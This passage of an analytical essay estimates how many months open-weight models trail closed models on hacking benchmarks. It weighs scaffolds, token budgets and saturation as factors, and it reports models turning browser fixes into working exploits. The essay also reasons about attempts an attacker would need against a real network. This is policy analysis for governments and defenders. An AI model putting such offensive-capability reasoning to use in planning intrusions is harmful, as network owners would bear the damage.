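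The results soon became outdated as a measure of open-weight models. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai trained the same base model further, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The scores are Z.ai's own, although its figure for GLM-5.2 matches the institutes'. Even after this improvement, in October Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models.

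### Two kinds of lag

None of these measurements compares a carefully tuned open-weight model with closed ones, and there are two reasonable ways to do it.

The tuned lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance in an ordinary scaffold and an open-weight model reaching it with any scaffold and budget. The equal-treatment lag is the same interval when both models use the same scaffold and budget.

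Suppose closed models gain 3 points a month on some benchmark and the best open-weight model is 12 points behind. The lag is 12/3, or 4 months. A new scaffold then adds 6 points to the open-weight model's score. The model is now 6 points behind closed models in their ordinary scaffold, so the tuned lag is 2 months. If the same scaffold adds 4 points to closed models, the open-weight model is 12 − 6 + 4 = 10 points behind, and the equal-treatment lag is 3.3 months. This assumes that earlier closed models would also have gained 4 points. If the scaffold adds 6 points to both, the equal-treatment lag stays at 4 months, and if it adds more to closed models than to the open-weight model, the lag grows.

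The tuned lag suits questions about absolute danger. If a closed model could break into a certain kind of network when its developer first tested it, a government will want to know when anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same. The danger to that network's owner is the same whether or not closed models have improved in the meantime.

The equal-treatment lag is the right measure for questions about relative advantage. A company that uses a closed model to find and fix its own vulnerabilities wants to stay ahead of attackers who use open-weight models, and it can adopt better scaffolds too. But it has an advantage only if it does adopt them. If it runs last year's scaffold while attackers run this year's, the tuned lag describes its position.

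An open-weight model can also be dangerous while it is well behind the newest closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If GLM-5.3 costs about as much to run as AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, that sum would pay for more than twenty runs of 100 million tokens.

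### Why points do not convert cleanly into months

The invented case works because closed models improve by exactly 3 points a month. Real progress is much less regular.

In early 2026, open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of 8 points on Epoch's index, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, yet Epoch puts the lag for the same period at four months. The lenient test explains some of this discrepancy, since the stricter rule gives six months. The uneven pace of closed models probably explains much of the rest.

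Raschka's figures show this unevenness within a single year. On 3 December 2026, the closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the Progress Index. Of the two open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The 14 points between Kimi and Ergo therefore correspond to 84 days, while the 31 points between Kimi and Fable 5.2 correspond to only 93.

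Closed models also advance in steps, because their best score changes only when a new model comes out. A scaffold's effect on the lag can therefore depend on how the lag is measured. Suppose the best closed model has scored 60 since January and a new one scores 72 in May. An open-weight model that scores 60 in May is four months behind. If a scaffold raises its score to 66, the lag is still four months when measured from the release of the latest closed model it matches or beats, but zero when measured from the release of the first closed model to score at least 66, which came out in May.

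A large jump in closed models' capability can leave open-weight models behind for a long time. Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's hacking index. Barry's lag of six to seven months, measured in mid-October, corresponds to closed models from March or April. GLM-5.3 may therefore have caught up with the models just before Mythos Preview but not with Mythos Preview itself. If so, the lag will keep growing until an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, and a scaffold that adds only a few points won't change that.

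Saturation also distorts the conversion, because each further point takes a larger improvement as scores approach 100%. UK AISI and CAISI allow for this by measuring the odds of success, with 400 points on their scale representing a tenfold increase. A rise from 50% to 91% then counts as much as one from 91% to 99%.

Whether a scaffold narrows the gap can depend on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or odds. Suppose, as an invented example, that a scaffold raises an open-weight model's score from 78% to 84% and a closed model's from 90% to 94%. The gap falls from 12 points to 10. But the open-weight model's odds of success rise by a factor of about 1.5 and the closed model's by about 1.7, so the gap widens in terms of odds.

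An average score can also rise without any progress on the hardest tasks. Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench consists entirely of credit for the earlier stages. A scaffold that helped it trigger more crashes would raise the score and appear to cut months from the lag, even if the model still never completed an attack. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about ordinary work in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They argue that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for anything of economic value, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that earn closed developers their revenue. Raschka's lags for R1 and Kimi K3, 130 and 95 days, barely reflect that difference.

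### The case that scaffolds and compute erase most of the lag

The best evidence for a much shorter lag is the effect of a larger token budget. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that used 291 hacking tasks to measure models' time horizons. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

Horizons in this study have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. With five times as many tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which is about 1.8 doublings, or roughly ten months of progress. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. If an open-weight model gained a little more than half as many doublings from the larger budget as GPT-5.3 Codex did, it would match closed models on the smaller budget, and the tuned lag would be close to zero.

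That step is an extrapolation, because the figures for the larger budget come from a closed model. An open-weight model might stall early and waste the extra tokens, as GLM-5.2 did after step 11 of AISI's network. But open-weight models are often cheaper to run, so their users can better afford a budget five times as large.

Kimi K3 completed the full attack once in ten attempts, which supports the same argument. Its average progress is far behind that of the leading closed models, but it is one of the few models that have completed the exercise. If its true success rate is 10%, 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of at least one success. But one success in ten attempts is weak evidence of the true rate, which could easily be as low as 1%. At that rate, the same 90% chance would take about 230 attempts, and early failures against a real network might alert the defenders.

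Some scaffold experiments also support this. For example, Huang and colleagues' tuned scaffold raised the open-weight GLM-5's score by 23 points. AISI found that the best scaffolds of late 2024 improved performance more than a new generation of models did, which suggests that tuning can make up for a lag of several months. However, the advantage from scaffolds had shrunk by the end of 2025.

### The case that they barely change it

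Closed models gain from the same measures. Extra tokens might bring an open-weight model up to GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon of 3.1 hours, but the same extra tokens raised GPT-5.3 Codex's own horizon to 10.5 hours. Huang and colleagues' scaffold also improved GPT-5.3 Codex by exactly as much as it improved the open-weight Qwen3.5.

AISI's tests provide the most direct evidence of what happens to the lag when open and closed models get the same larger token budget. AISI repeated its comparison on the full set of 96 short hacking tasks with 50 million tokens per task, whereas its main results allowed 2.5 million per attempt. Each open-weight model still performed most like the same closed models as before, so the lag did not change.

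This check could miss a small change in the lag, because AISI matches each open-weight model with a closed one, and closed models come out weeks or months apart. The set of tasks also changed along with the budget. AISI varied the budget but not the scaffold, so the check gives little evidence of what a scaffold built for GLM-5.2 might add.

Z.ai's results for ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, suggest that extra running time adds less than further training. GLM-5.2 completed 29 tasks within two hours and 39 within six. GLM-5.3, which has the same base model but more training, completed 105 and 130. Tripling the time increased the number of completed tasks by about a third for GLM-5.2 and a quarter for GLM-5.3, while the further training more than tripled the two-hour total. These are again the developer's own figures, but they fit the pattern in computer use, where newer models quickly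 overtook older ones that had extra help.

Scaffolds and extra inference-time compute also help less on hard tasks. Kim and colleagues' optimised scaffolds raised small models' average scores much more than their coverage of the hardest questions. If Kimi K3 has no chance of reaching the final stage of an ExploitBench task, more attempts will not get it there, and none of its 41 results suggests that it has a chance.

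### Which argument is stronger

Most of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different lags. The evidence that scaffolds and extra inference-time compute erase the lag concerns the tuned lag, while the evidence that they barely matter concerns the equal-treatment lag, so both findings can be true of the same model at the same time.

How far the tuned lag shrinks depends largely on how thoroughly evaluators tested the closed model at release. If the first test used a simple scaffold and 2 million tokens per task, later users of open-weight models have a lot of room to catch up with that result by using more inference compute. They have little room if the first test used the best available scaffold and a very large token budget, as a careful evaluator's should. A government can therefore make its own estimate of the warning time more reliable by testing closed models more thoroughly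 when they come out.

The tuned lag could plausibly shrink by several months on hacking tasks where an attacker can recognise success and try again in private. There is little reason to expect it to shrink on tasks that the open-weight model never completes. The available results suggest that the equal-treatment lag usually changes by weeks at most, though it occasionally changes much more when a scaffold fixes a fault that affected only the open-weight model.

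No published measurement directly settles whether the lag shrinks. Settling it would require testing closed models from the past year and the best current open-weight models on tasks none of them has seen, each with an ordinary and a tuned scaffold, at small and large budgets. AISI already has most of what this test needs. Rerunning GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones with a scaffold designed to help with long plans would show whether the stall at step 11 comes from the model's hacking skill or its planning, and whether the scaffold also helps Opus 4.6 get further.
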